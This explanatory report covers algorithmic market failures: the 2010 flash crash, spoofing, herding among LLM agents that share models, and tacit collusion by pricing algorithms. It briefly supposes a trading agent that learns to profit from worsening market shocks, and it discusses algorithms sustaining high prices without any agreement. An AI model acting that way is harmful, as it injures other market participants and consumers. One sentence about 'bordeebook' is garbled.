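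Neither bookseller could have found the problem by checking only its own program, because it depended on both programs. But a maximum price set by either one would have prevented it. Profnath eventually noticed and cut its price. The harm was slight, since buyers could still get a used copy for $35.54.

### How selling moves a price

The flash crash began in the market for the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract on an index of 500 large US companies. A futures contract fixes a price today for a deal that the two sides settle later. The E-mini settles in cash, and each contract is worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 at the time of the crash. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis as a hedge. If the index drops, the profit on the contracts offsets some of the loss on the shares.

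The exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that no one has accepted yet. Someone who wants to sell immediately gets the highest price a buyer has offered, and a large sale uses up the offers at that price and continues at lower ones. Suppose buyers want 500 contracts at 1,100.00 and another 500 at each step of 0.25 below that. A sale of 1,000 contracts uses up two steps, and the last contract sells for 1,099.75. If buyers want only 50 contracts at each step, the same sale uses up twenty steps and the price falls to 1,095.25, nineteen times as far.

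Many of the waiting offers come from market makers, traders who offer to buy and sell throughout the day and earn the small difference between the two prices. They help buyers and sellers who arrive at different moments, but they try not to hold many contracts, because the price could move against them. Some stock exchanges oblige market makers to keep quoting prices. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues point out in *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, that nobody in the E-mini had such a duty. Market makers were therefore free to leave.

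Suppose some programs sell whenever the price falls. If a 1% fall triggers sales that push the price down by another *g*%, those sales trigger a further fall of *g*²%, and so on. When *g* is below 1, the total fall is 1/(1 − *g*)%. A *g* of 0.5 turns a 1% fall into 2%, and a *g* of 0.9 turns it into 10%. When *g* is 1 or more, the falls have no finite total, and the price keeps dropping until new buyers arrive, the sellers run out or the exchange halts trading. This is the same condition as in the booksellers' case, applied to price changes instead of price levels.

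The value of *g* is the number of contracts that programs sell after a 1% fall, multiplied by how far each sale moves the price. The effect of each sale depends on the order book, and it roughly doubles if half the waiting buyers leave, even if the selling programs stay the same. A *g* of 0.4 then becomes 0.8, and a 1% fall that would have grown to 1.7% grows to 5%. No real market has a constant *g*, but the calculation shows why selling that is harmless at noon can be dangerous at 2:45 p.m. if buyers have left.

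### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators investigated the crash: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Preliminary figures from the SEC (2010) show how far prices had fallen since the previous day's close.

| New York time | S&P 500 index | E-mini futures |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | −1.78% | −1.78% |
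| 2:40 p.m. | −4.35% | −4.43% |
| 2:45–2:47 p.m. | −8.58% | −9.18% |
| 3:00 p.m. | −4.90% | −5.12% |
| 4:00 p.m. | −3.30% | −3.48% |

Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and buyers were becoming scarce by mid-afternoon. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. to hedge shares it owned. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed the seller was Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager. The company used a program that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

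At first there were enough buyers, including long-term investors and high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade rapidly and rarely hold a position for long. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought the cheap E-minis while selling individual stocks or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades carried the selling pressure from the futures market into the stock market.

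The high-frequency traders soon had as many contracts as they were willing to hold. Shortly before the fall ended, they sold about 2,000 of them aggressively, and the price dropped further. They also began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

By 2:45:28, buy orders at all prices totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the total at the start of the day. The sell program had been selling about 2,600 contracts a minute on average, so it could have filled all the remaining buy orders in about 25 seconds.

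At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds. Its Stop Logic software triggers a pause when waiting orders are about to push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points in either direction. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but not trade. The exchange then ran an auction to find a price at which to restart. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to climb.

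CME Group (2010) credited the trading pause with giving traders time to supply the missing liquidity. The timing supports this, although we can't tell from one event what would have happened without a pause. Because buyers could add orders during the pause and sellers couldn't trade against them, each later sale probably moved the price less.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Small investors often leave stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if a share drops to a certain price. These orders reached the market when hardly anyone was buying. Some sales went through at a cent or so because market makers had posted stub quotes, offers at absurd prices that they never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. These were about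 0.3% of the 7.1 million trades in those twenty minutes, and the exchanges later cancelled them. By 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop.

### How rising volume sped up the sale

A rule that sells 9% of recent volume seems cautious because a seller can usually trade more in a busy market without disturbing the price. In the three days before the crash, traders exchanged about 5,900 E-mini contracts a minute during the main trading hours, according to Kirilenko and colleagues' data. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and finished in roughly two hours and twenty minutes. On 6 May it finished within about 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

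The flaw is that volume counts trades, not buyers. If a high-frequency trader buys a contract and three others pass it along within a second, the market records four trades, although no long-term investor has bought anything. The sell program responds to the higher volume by selling more in the next minute, which gives the high-frequency traders more contracts to pass along.

This loop has its own condition for explosive growth. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute for reasons unrelated to the sell program, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times, including the original sale. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, it will sell 0.09 × (10,000 + *mS*) in the next. Its sales settle at 900/(1 − 0.09*m*) a minute if 0.09*m* is below 1, and otherwise grow without limit.

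| Trades per contract sold (*m*) | Sales per minute, once settled |
|---|---|
| 1 | 989 |
| 5 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 9,000 |
| 12 | keep growing |

The threshold is just over eleven trades per contract. The program sold an average of 2,600 contracts a minute during the fall, which implies a total volume of about 29,000 contracts a minute, nearly five times the usual figure. Part of the increase came from traders reacting to the news from Europe, so the increase can't be used to calculate *m*.

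The volume loop also can't explain the price fall by itself. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 or so after it, mostly while prices were rising. It followed the same rule during the crash and the recovery, but prices moved differently because the number of buyers in the order book differed.

### The dispute over causes

The regulators' report treats the large sale as the trigger and the loss of liquidity as the reason it did so much damage. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, summed up its conclusion as "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). Waddell & Reed had said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and hadn't intended to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney (2010). The sale made up less than 1.6% of the day's E-mini volume, since traders exchanged more than twice the usual 2.4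 million contracts. That percentage is a little misleading, though, because much of the volume came from traders reselling the same contracts to one another, while Waddell & Reed was only selling.

Nanex, a market data company, raised the more serious objection that the program only placed offers and waited for buyers to accept them. If so, the program never took the best waiting bid and couldn't have pushed the price down in the way the order-book example describes. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two economists who studied the seller's trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price, and half were limit orders, which set a minimum price. They also argued that the link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down, which would have cut the seller off from buyers in the stock market. Another research team found signs of abnormally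 one-sided trading hours before the crash. These findings, which Kirilenko and colleagues summarise, suggest the market was already fragile, so they add to the regulators' account more than they contradict it.

#### High-frequency traders

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues examined the trades of more than 15,000 E-mini accounts on 6 May and the three days before. Among accounts that traded throughout the day but held few contracts, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, and the market makers never held more than 1,500 combined. During the fall, long-term investors sold almost 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, which was far more than the high-frequency traders had ever held.

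The researchers then tested whether either group changed how it responded to price movements while the market was falling. The market makers did, but the high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous days.

A rule that stays the same can do harm when conditions change, so this result does not clear the high-frequency traders, although people sometimes treat it that way. The multiplier bordeebook used never changed either. The study also found that high-frequency traders often took the last available offers just before a price moved. On the three earlier days they accounted for about 34% of aggressive selling, meaning sales that accept a waiting buyer's price, but for 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the price dropped a step. They behaved similarly on 6 May. This practice takes a small profit from slower traders when there are plenty of buyers, but when buyers are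 scarce it uses up bids that might have slowed the fall.

The study's data cover completed trades, not cancelled orders, so they can't show who withdrew from the order book or who filled it with fake orders. The study is also not an independent check on the official account, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors, and the regulators based part of their report on an early version of the study.

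#### Navinder Sarao

In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home, with fraud and spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to give others a false impression of supply or demand. According to the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2015), Sarao placed groups of sell orders of 200 to 900 contracts each, when the average order in the market was for about 7.

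Sarao switched his main program on with a mouse click, and it typically placed five large sell orders at different prices, all slightly above the lowest asking price. When the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, usually in less than half a second, so that nobody could accept them. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices. Sarao could then buy at the lower price, switch the program off and sell after the price recovered.

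Sarao admitted in the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) that he switched this program on about 14 times on 6 May 2010. It generated about 85 orders, which on average made up over 20% of the sell side of the order book while it was running. If buyers took those orders for genuine supply, some probably offered less or left the market, which would have made it more fragile before and during the large sale. By coincidence, a CME letter to Sarao about some of his earlier cancelled orders was dated the same day.

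Press reports linked the plea closely to the crash. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) described the charges as alleging that he contributed to it. The facts he admitted include his orders on 6 May, but not that those orders caused the crash, and the spoofing charge to which he pleaded guilty concerns a trade in March 2014. The two sides negotiated the admitted facts, which only had to establish his guilt, so they don't settle whether his orders caused the crash.

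The best argument against making Sarao the main cause is that he did the same thing many times, almost always without a crash. He used the program about 3,653 times, including on the two days before the crash, and made at least $12.9 million from spoofing between 2009 and 2014. He may still have made this crash more likely, because on 6 May he was adding pressure to a market already short of buyers. The CFTC's settlement accused him of manipulating the market on at least 12 days and imposed $38 million in penalties, according to MLex's *Flash crash trader pleads guilty, agrees to $38 million fine* (2016), but those penalties don't measure how much he contributed to the crash.

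On balance, the evidence favours the regulators' explanation that a very large sale hit a market with few buyers, and that programs reacting to price and volume made both problems worse. The one amendment is that Sarao's fake orders may have contributed to the shortage of buyers, although nobody has shown how much.

### Was it a collective harm?

The booksellers' case passes all three tests from the start of this report. Both programs followed their rules, neither could have produced a $23 million price alone, and neither owner wanted one.

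The flash crash mostly passes the test too. The sell program kept to its 9% target, the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, and the stop-loss orders sold when prices reached the levels investors had chosen. A sale of 75,000 contracts would have lowered the price somewhat in any market, but it caused a crash only because of how other traders reacted. Waddell & Reed also had no reason to want a crash, because a seller loses money when the price falls during the sale.

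Sarao's part is different because he meant to mislead other traders. But he profited from small price movements that soon reversed, and his method did not require the market to collapse. So it makes sense to class his orders as manipulation and the crash as a collective harm they may have contributed to.

Trading losses only transfer money between traders, so the harm lies in false prices and lost trust. The size of that harm is hard to estimate. The Los Angeles Times reported in October 2010 that people blamed the crash for some of the slowdown in trading since May, but other worries, such as the European debt crisis, could also have kept investors away.

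### Later flash events

Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such episodes may be a lasting feature of automated markets. They point to 15 October 2014, when the price of US government bonds shot up and fell back within about twelve minutes, with no news to explain it. A joint report by US authorities found no single cause. Trading continued throughout, and no sale was comparable to Waddell & Reed's, so a flash event can happen without one huge order.

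On 7 October 2016 the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar early in the Asian trading day, when few dealers were active, and soon recovered much of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements concluded that several factors had combined. One was that the CME had paused trading in sterling futures, whose price some dealers' programs used as a guide in the main currency market. Without that guide, some of them stopped quoting prices. A pause probably helped in 2010, when it stopped the market in which the selling was concentrated. In 2016 it may have made matters worse, because trading continued elsewhere with less information. (US regulators also introduced pauses for individual shares after the 2010 crash.)

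On 2 May 2022, a typing mistake set off a brief crash in share indices in several European countries. A trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, and a program sold about $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. This case fails the first test because nobody meant the program to sell so much, although other traders' reactions may have made the fall larger.

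### What a language model would change

Suppose Waddell & Reed had given its sale to an LLM agent and told it to finish that afternoon without moving the price much. A capable agent would probably have noticed that the price was collapsing and slowed down. It might also have read the news from Europe and waited for a calmer day. An LLM agent that saw used copies of a book on sale for $35.54 would be unlikely to charge $1.7 million for a new one. But a minimum price for the contracts and a maximum price for the book would have worked too, and each takes a line or two of code.

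Agents built on language models would be subject to the same feedback loop. A seller's agent can control how much it sells, but how far each sale moves the price depends on how many buyers remain. Better judgement could even make buyers disappear faster, because a market maker's agent that recognises a crash early will withdraw its offers early. This protects its owner but leaves everyone else with a thinner order book. If many market makers' agents run on the same model, they may all withdraw at once.

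A language model often needs a second or more to consider a decision, and Sarao's program could move its orders in less than half that time. Trading firms are therefore more likely to have a model write or supervise faster programs than to have it make every trade. The fast programs can still form a feedback loop between the model's checks. A supervisor that looked at the market at 2:40 p.m. on 6 May and again five minutes later would have missed most of the steepest fall.

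Investigators could calculate what the fixed rule of 2010 would do at any volume. LLM agents are less predictable, so to estimate *g* for a market full of them, researchers would have to run them together many times in a simulated market, with order books of different depths, and measure how far prices fall.

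## Herding among agents that share models and signals

Agents can sell together without reacting to one another's trades. If a thousand agents run on the same model, read the same news and follow the same loss limit, one event can make them all sell at once, before price changes cause any further selling, and each owner may well consider the decision prudent.

Investors who used similar models herded long before AI. In 1987, funds with $60–90 billion of US shares used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares by formula as prices fell, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling in that October's crash. In August 2007, funds that traded on mathematical models held similar positions and all cut them at the same time. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) treats both episodes as precedents for AI agents that manage people's savings.

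### What the agents have in common

Many agents use the same model because a few companies supply most of the market. Kohli cites figures that give one provider 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, and three providers 88% of business spending on model access. Agents that use different providers' models may still behave alike. Two leading models' ratings of the sentiment of financial news had a correlation of 0.78. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross and So (2026) simulated a market with LLM traders and found that the traders' behaviour became more correlated as the models became more capable.

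Agents also read the same data. This is often harmless or even useful, because a company's share price ought to fall if the company is in trouble. In Ross and So's simulation, adding agents lowered the risk to the market when their shared reasoning was accurate, but the correlation between them became harmful when they all received the same misinformation.

Prompts are a less obvious link between agents. A firm that offers an investment app gives every customer's agent the same standing instructions, such as "protect the client's capital", so a million customers can depend on how a model interprets that phrase.

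The last element that agents share is the risk limit, which is often separate from the model. One example in Kohli's simulation is a volatility target, a rule that cuts risky holdings when their value swings too much. A client with 60% of their savings in shares has a target of 12% a year. If the portfolio's estimated volatility rises to 18%, the agent keeps two-thirds of the risky holdings (12 ÷ 18) and sells the rest. This is sensible for the client, but agents estimate volatility from the same prices, so they all sell about a third of their risky holdings at roughly the same time, and their sales make prices swing even more.

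### Why adding more agents stops helping

A large crowd of independent traders is fairly predictable because most purchases cancel out sales. Correlation limits how far this can go. Suppose each of *n* agents decides how much to buy or sell, each decision has variance σ², and every pair of decisions has correlation ρ. The variance of the total contains *n* terms of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average decision:

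σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

The second part shrinks as more agents join, but the first part stays the same. The table shows the standard deviation of the average, which is the square root of its variance, as a percentage of one agent's standard deviation.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 10% | 24% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 23% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 22% | 55% |

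If one agent's daily trade has a standard deviation of £100, the combined trade of a thousand independent agents has a standard deviation of about £3,200. If the correlation between any two agents' trades is 0.3, the combined standard deviation is about £55,000, so the market typically has to absorb net orders about 17 times as large. This £55,000 is 55% of what it would be if all the agents traded identically, and adding another 999,000 agents would leave that percentage almost unchanged. In a very large crowd with correlation ρ, the average trade varies as much as the average trade of 1/ρ independent agents, which is just over three agents when ρ is 0.3.

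In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach the same conclusion about extreme losses. They show that when agents share a model, the group's expected shortfall (its average loss in the worst cases) cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents join.

The formula assumes that ρ is constant, which is optimistic. Agents may disagree on quiet days and then hit their loss limits together in a crash, so a correlation measured in a calm month could be much too low. Share prices already behave this way. In the data Kohli uses, the average correlation between 20 large US companies' shares was 0.18 in calm markets and 0.48 in stressed ones.

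### A simulated run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 working paper in the European Central Bank's series, tested whether AI agents would cause a run on an investment fund. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can either withdraw now or stay until later. Anyone who withdraws gets 1. To pay them, the fund has to sell assets in a hurry, which uses up 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out. The investors who stay share what is left. If *W* investors withdraw, each one who stays receives

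2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) ÷ (50 − *W*)

where θ measures how well the fund's investments are doing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody withdraws but only 0.79 if the other 29 investors all do. An investor should stay if they expect fewer than 20 withdrawals and leave if they expect more, so either expectation can be self-fulfilling. Leaving is best whatever the others do when θ is below 0.5, and staying is best when θ is above about 0.77.

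The researchers first trained 30 Q-learning agents, which keep a running estimate of what each action earns and update it by trial and error. They ran the training for 500,000 rounds and repeated it 25 times. The agents coordinated almost perfectly, leaving together when θ was below about 0.56 and staying together when it was higher.

Then the researchers made θ the probability that the fund would pay out at all, so an investor who stayed got either the full return or nothing. The average return did not change, so in theory the agents' behavior should not have changed either. But the learning agents ran on healthy funds, withdrawing until θ reached roughly 0.85, well into the range where staying pays more on average whatever anyone else does.

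Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids even cold ones. At θ = 0.85, staying earns 1.7 on average if everyone stays. Each time the fund fails, the agent's estimate drops by 10%, so six failures in a row take it from 1.7 to 0.90. That is below the 1 that leaving always earns, so the agent starts to leave. It also experiments less as training goes on, so it rarely discovers that it was wrong. Its withdrawals also reduce what the other agents earn by staying. When the researchers had a failed fund pay back 0.75 instead of nothing, again with the same average return, the point at which agents stopped withdrawing fell by about 0.2.

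For the second type of agent, the researchers sent the same description of the game to DeepSeek's R1 model 30 separate times, once for each investor. These LLM agents calculated the average return, so they hardly reacted to the risk of failure. They also worked out the break-even number of withdrawals almost exactly.

But in the middle range, where the best choice depends on what others do, some agents withdrew and others stayed, even though they ran on the same model with identical instructions and the researchers had set its randomness to the minimum. In their written reasoning, some assumed that everyone would choose the best outcome for the group, some that everyone would play safe, and others that each investor was equally likely to do either. Tiny numerical differences between runs of the model were enough to change an agent's choice.

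The agents stopped disagreeing about what other investors would do when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ instead of the true value. All 30 then reasoned that investors would withdraw if their estimates were below a certain cut-off. With θ at 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed, only because their estimates differed.

Agents that share a model can therefore decide differently when the choice is close, but they all do the same thing when it isn't. The experiment also used only one language model, and each LLM agent decided once, without seeing anyone else leave.

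### When model concentration matters

Kohli's October 2026 simulation models ordinary savers who have agents run their portfolios. It uses daily returns on the shares of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. Each agent forms views on the shares, adjusts its client's portfolio, checks the risk and trades. Half the agents have a volatility target, and 30% halve their client's risky holdings after a 15% loss. Clients consult their agents more often after large market moves. In the main version, the agents manage 5% of the market.

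Kohli estimates the correlation between agents' views from three numbers. Two randomly chosen users have the same provider 66% of the time. Models from different providers share about 48% of the variation in their views. Kohli also assumes that the client's own circumstances account for 40% of each agent's view. The correlation is then 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or 0.49, so the agents of even millions of clients hold views only as varied as those of about two independent investors. If the market were split among a very large number of small providers, the correlation would still be 0.29, equivalent to 3.5 investors.

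In the simulation, Kohli measured the market-wide fall that the agents' own trades caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was at least 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Dividing the clients equally among ten providers made no measurable difference to the size of the fall.

An agent with a high opinion of one company usually buys its shares and sells another's. If a million agents share that opinion, the two prices move apart, but the market as a whole barely moves. The whole market falls only when agents move out of shares altogether, which in this model they do mainly because of their risk rules. Giving agents different volatility targets and loss limits reduced the worst falls by 52%. Because they acted faster, the agents also caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older kind of automated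 adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client once a month.

Concentration among providers does matter when one of them makes a mistake. Kohli gave all the agents of one provider a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days. The market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, by 0.67% if it served 40%, and by 0.19% if it served 10%. If every provider's agents received the false view, the market fell by over 1.2%, regardless of how clients were divided among providers.

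Kohli also replayed past crises with agents added. If agents had managed 10% of the market, these companies' shares would have fallen almost nine percentage points more in the 2020 crash than the 39.7% they actually lost. The low point of the 2008 crisis would have been slightly higher, because the agents sold early and began to buy again before the bottom. These results suggest that the danger is greatest in fast crashes.

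These figures depend on large simplifications. The agents follow formulas and aren't language models, and no traders step in to buy when the agents have pushed prices too low. Agents don't yet manage savings on a large scale, so Kohli, an independent researcher, had no real trades to compare with the results. The finding about concentration also holds only if most views are about which shares to own. If a popular model concluded that people should own fewer shares of any kind, the result would look more like the experiment with false gloom. The distinction between shared opinions and shared risk rules is useful even if the exact percentages are wrong.

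### Do language models follow the crowd?

Some Federal Reserve research suggests that language models herd less than people do. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, ran classic laboratory experiments on investment decisions with language models. In a typical experiment, people trade one after another, and each has a private clue about an asset's value and can see earlier trades. The models relied mostly on their private information and made more rational decisions than people. If more investors took advice from such models, there might be fewer price bubbles.

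Following others can be rational, however. Suppose each trader's clue is right 70% of the time and the price is fixed. The first two traders' clues point to buying, so both buy. The third trader's clue points to selling, but two clues against one still leave a 70% chance that buying is right, so the third trader should buy too. The same reasoning applies to everyone who comes later, so a thousand people can end up buying because of the first two clues.

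Hansen and Lee found that explicitly guiding the models to maximise profit could make them herd in this rational way. The models had also picked up some human biases. An instruction that an agent's owner considers harmless may therefore affect how much the agent imitates others.

Herding in these experiments means ignoring one's own signal to copy other people. The agents in Kohli's model instead sell together because they all have the same signal and follow the same rule. A thousand copies of a model can sell in the same minute even if each ignores what the others do. The Federal Reserve result is therefore reassuring about imitation, but not about the risk that agents sharing a model and a signal will sell together.

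In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) got much worse results from language models than Anand and colleagues did. They tested seven leading models in simulated bank runs and in debt rollovers, where lenders decide whether to renew a borrower's loans. 77% of the bank-run episodes and 83% of the debt episodes ended in failure, even though nobody told the agents to cause trouble.

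A likely reason for the difference is that Fu and colleagues' agents changed the financial conditions that other agents faced. A few early withdrawals can weaken a bank enough that withdrawing becomes sensible even for an agent that would have stayed at the start. The LLM agents in the fund experiment made a single decision and never saw a run begin. Q-learning agents learned from hundreds of thousands of rounds, so rare losses had time to distort their estimates. None of these studies shows that one type of agent is always safer. The results depend on what the agents know, how often they decide, and whether they learn from average outcomes or from unexpected losses.

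### Customers that all switch at once

Herding can also disrupt markets where nobody is investing. Suppose the agents of 1,000 households order groceries from two online shops, and each shop can deliver 600 orders a day. If households choose for different reasons, each shop gets around 500 orders. If every agent picks the cheaper shop, a shop that cuts its price by one penny gets all 1,000. It delivers 600 and turns away 400, while most of the other shop's vans stand idle. If the other shop then cuts its price by two pence, it gets all 1,000 orders the next day and has to turn away 400.

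Agents that one shop turns away can try the other, so every household still gets its groceries. But to serve everyone who might turn up, each shop would need enough vans for 1,000 orders, and together they would pay for the capacity to make 2,000 deliveries a day when only 1,000 are needed. Households would eventually pay for the unused capacity through higher prices, even though each agent had found its owner the cheapest groceries.

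Banks are much more exposed, because they lend out or invest most of their customers' deposits. They can do this only because customers normally withdraw at different times. Suppose a bank has a million customers with equal balances, and each has a 1% chance of moving their money on any given day. If they decide independently, about 10,000 leave each day, with a standard deviation of about 100. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.3, the average stays the same, but the standard deviation rises to about 54,500. On most days hardly anyone leaves, but occasionally a large share of customers leave together, and a bank that had planned for 11,000 departures would run out of cash on such a day.

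Savers' agents may move money to get a better interest rate. If many of them are instructed to switch whenever another bank pays 0.25 percentage points more, a competitor's new offer can make them all switch. As in the fund experiment, agents may also withdraw money because they expect other customers to do so. A bank that has to raise cash quickly sells assets at a loss, so customers are better off leaving before the others.

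Withdrawals made to earn a better interest rate can lead to withdrawals made out of fear. The first withdrawals drain the bank's cash, the bank sells assets at a loss, and agents that monitor the bank's health notice the loss and withdraw too. Deposit insurance addresses the fear, at least for balances below the insured limit, but insured savers still earn more elsewhere.

Bank runs can happen quickly without AI agents. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day, roughly a quarter of its deposits. Many of them were companies with large uninsured balances, whereas ordinary savers often leave money in low-interest accounts for years because moving it is a nuisance. That inertia costs savers interest but gives banks stable funding, and agents could remove it by making money easier to move. For now, restrictions on agents' access to bank accounts limit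 this effect.

### The Bank of England's reasoning

Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, explains in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* why trading agents could become alike even if they start out different. He imagines an agent called Val that buys assets priced below their true value. If Val does better than human traders, investors give it more money, and the humans leave the market. Once firms agree on the best design and can feed it all the available data, nobody has a financial reason to pay for a different one.

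Prices might be more accurate in normal times, but fewer traders would be left to disagree with a sudden fall and buy. As more money followed the same strategy, firms would also need to borrow more to keep up their profits, which would make any loss more dangerous. Hall saw this happen as a young trader in the 1990s, when banks and funds hired mathematicians to look for the same apparently free profits. LTCM, the leading hedge fund of the time, whose founders included Nobel prize winners, almost collapsed in 1998.

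Hall also suggested that human limitations help keep markets diverse. A trader with time to read only a tenth of the news will probably read a different tenth from the trader at the next desk, but two agents that both read all of it lose that difference. He added that similar risk limits could also cause agents to sell together, the channel that matters most in Kohli's simulation.

Another of his imagined agents, Flo, studies other traders' behaviour and could learn that it profits from unstable markets. It would then have a reason to make a shock worse. This problem is separate from monoculture, because it could arise even if Flo were the only agent of its kind.

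In her June 2026 speech, Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, was concerned that agents would respond identically to the same signal at the same moment, rather than that they would behave irrationally, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). That fits the simulations, where most of the damage comes from rules that make sense for each client. In a letter published in April, she had told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank would test for herding that could amplify sell-offs in stressed markets (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

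Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told the same committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. His warning about trading agents, which Jakubowski reported, came thirteen months later and was more urgent in tone. The two statements are compatible, since the first describes conditions at the time and the second describes a possible future.

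Danielsson (2024) also supports the warnings, using game theory to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe, because AI systems share data, act quickly, and have more reason to sell when others sell. A model of this kind shows that the argument is consistent, but not how large the effect would be.

### The case for more diverse views

Hall acknowledged that convergence isn't guaranteed, because agents trained on different data, set up differently and seeking profits over different periods could form a market as diverse as today's. He thought AI might well increase diversity at first and reduce it later. This is plausible because the first few AI traders add a new way of thinking to a market full of people, but once most traders are AIs, another one adds little variety.

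Personal advice could also make investors less alike, because an agent that knows each client's age, debts and plans has reason to recommend different things to different clients. Kohli's simulation partly supports this. When agents held strong views, more personal advice reduced crowding in individual shares by 15% but made the worst market-wide falls 17% larger. In the simulation, an extra order moves a share's price less if earlier orders have already pushed it a long way. Shared opinions produce one-sided orders in individual shares, and these reduce the price impact when the risk rules make all the agents sell. With more personal advice, more of the opinion-driven orders cancel out, so the joint selling moves prices further. Adding random noise to agents' views was worse, since it caused a lot of pointless trading without making the market safer.

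Differences in information can prevent a complete run. In the fund experiment where returns were certain, Q-learning agents no longer all withdrew in borderline cases when each received its own imprecise estimate of the fund's health, although more withdrew than theory predicts. These differences are fragile, because owners generally want their agents to have the best information, and competition pushes them all towards the same sources.

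Regulators would have to measure similarity among agents to manage it. Anand and colleagues want them to collect data on the types of AI that investors use. Kohli's results favour watching the agents' total buying and selling instead. Across 240 simulated markets, an index based on that total and on market prices explained 56% of the variation in later market-wide falls, while the concentration of providers explained none.

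Both approaches could miss private traders. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes building an agent that runs around the clock on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He argues that thousands of others are doing the same with the same few models while regulators survey banks. No compliance department oversees his own agent, and it files no reports. Its orders would count towards Kohli's total only if someone could tell that an agent had placed them.

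## Collusion without agreement among pricing and trading algorithms

Collusion normally requires sellers to agree, in a meeting or a message, to charge more than they otherwise would. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. In the textbook case, each seller keeps its price high because it expects that cutting it would start a price war.

People find tacit collusion difficult. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of early laboratory experiments, which found that it was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. Software might collude more easily, because it can watch every rival's price and react immediately. By 2015, more than a third of the sellers in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices.

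### How the threat of a price war keeps prices high

Suppose two petrol stations face the same payoffs as in the courier example. Each earns 10 a day if both charge a high price and 9 if both charge a low one, while a station that undercuts alone earns 11. If they competed for a single day, both would charge the low price.

But the stations compete every day. Suppose each charges the high price until the other undercuts it, and then charges the low price forever. A station that undercuts now gains 1 today and loses 1 on every later day. Keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total, and undercutting is worth 11 + 9δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, the value today of 1 earned tomorrow. The high price is the better choice if δ is above one half.

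In general, if *M* is the daily profit at the high price, *N* the profit at the competitive price and *D* the profit on the day of undercutting, the high price can last if

δ ≥ (*D* − *M*)/(*D* − *N*)

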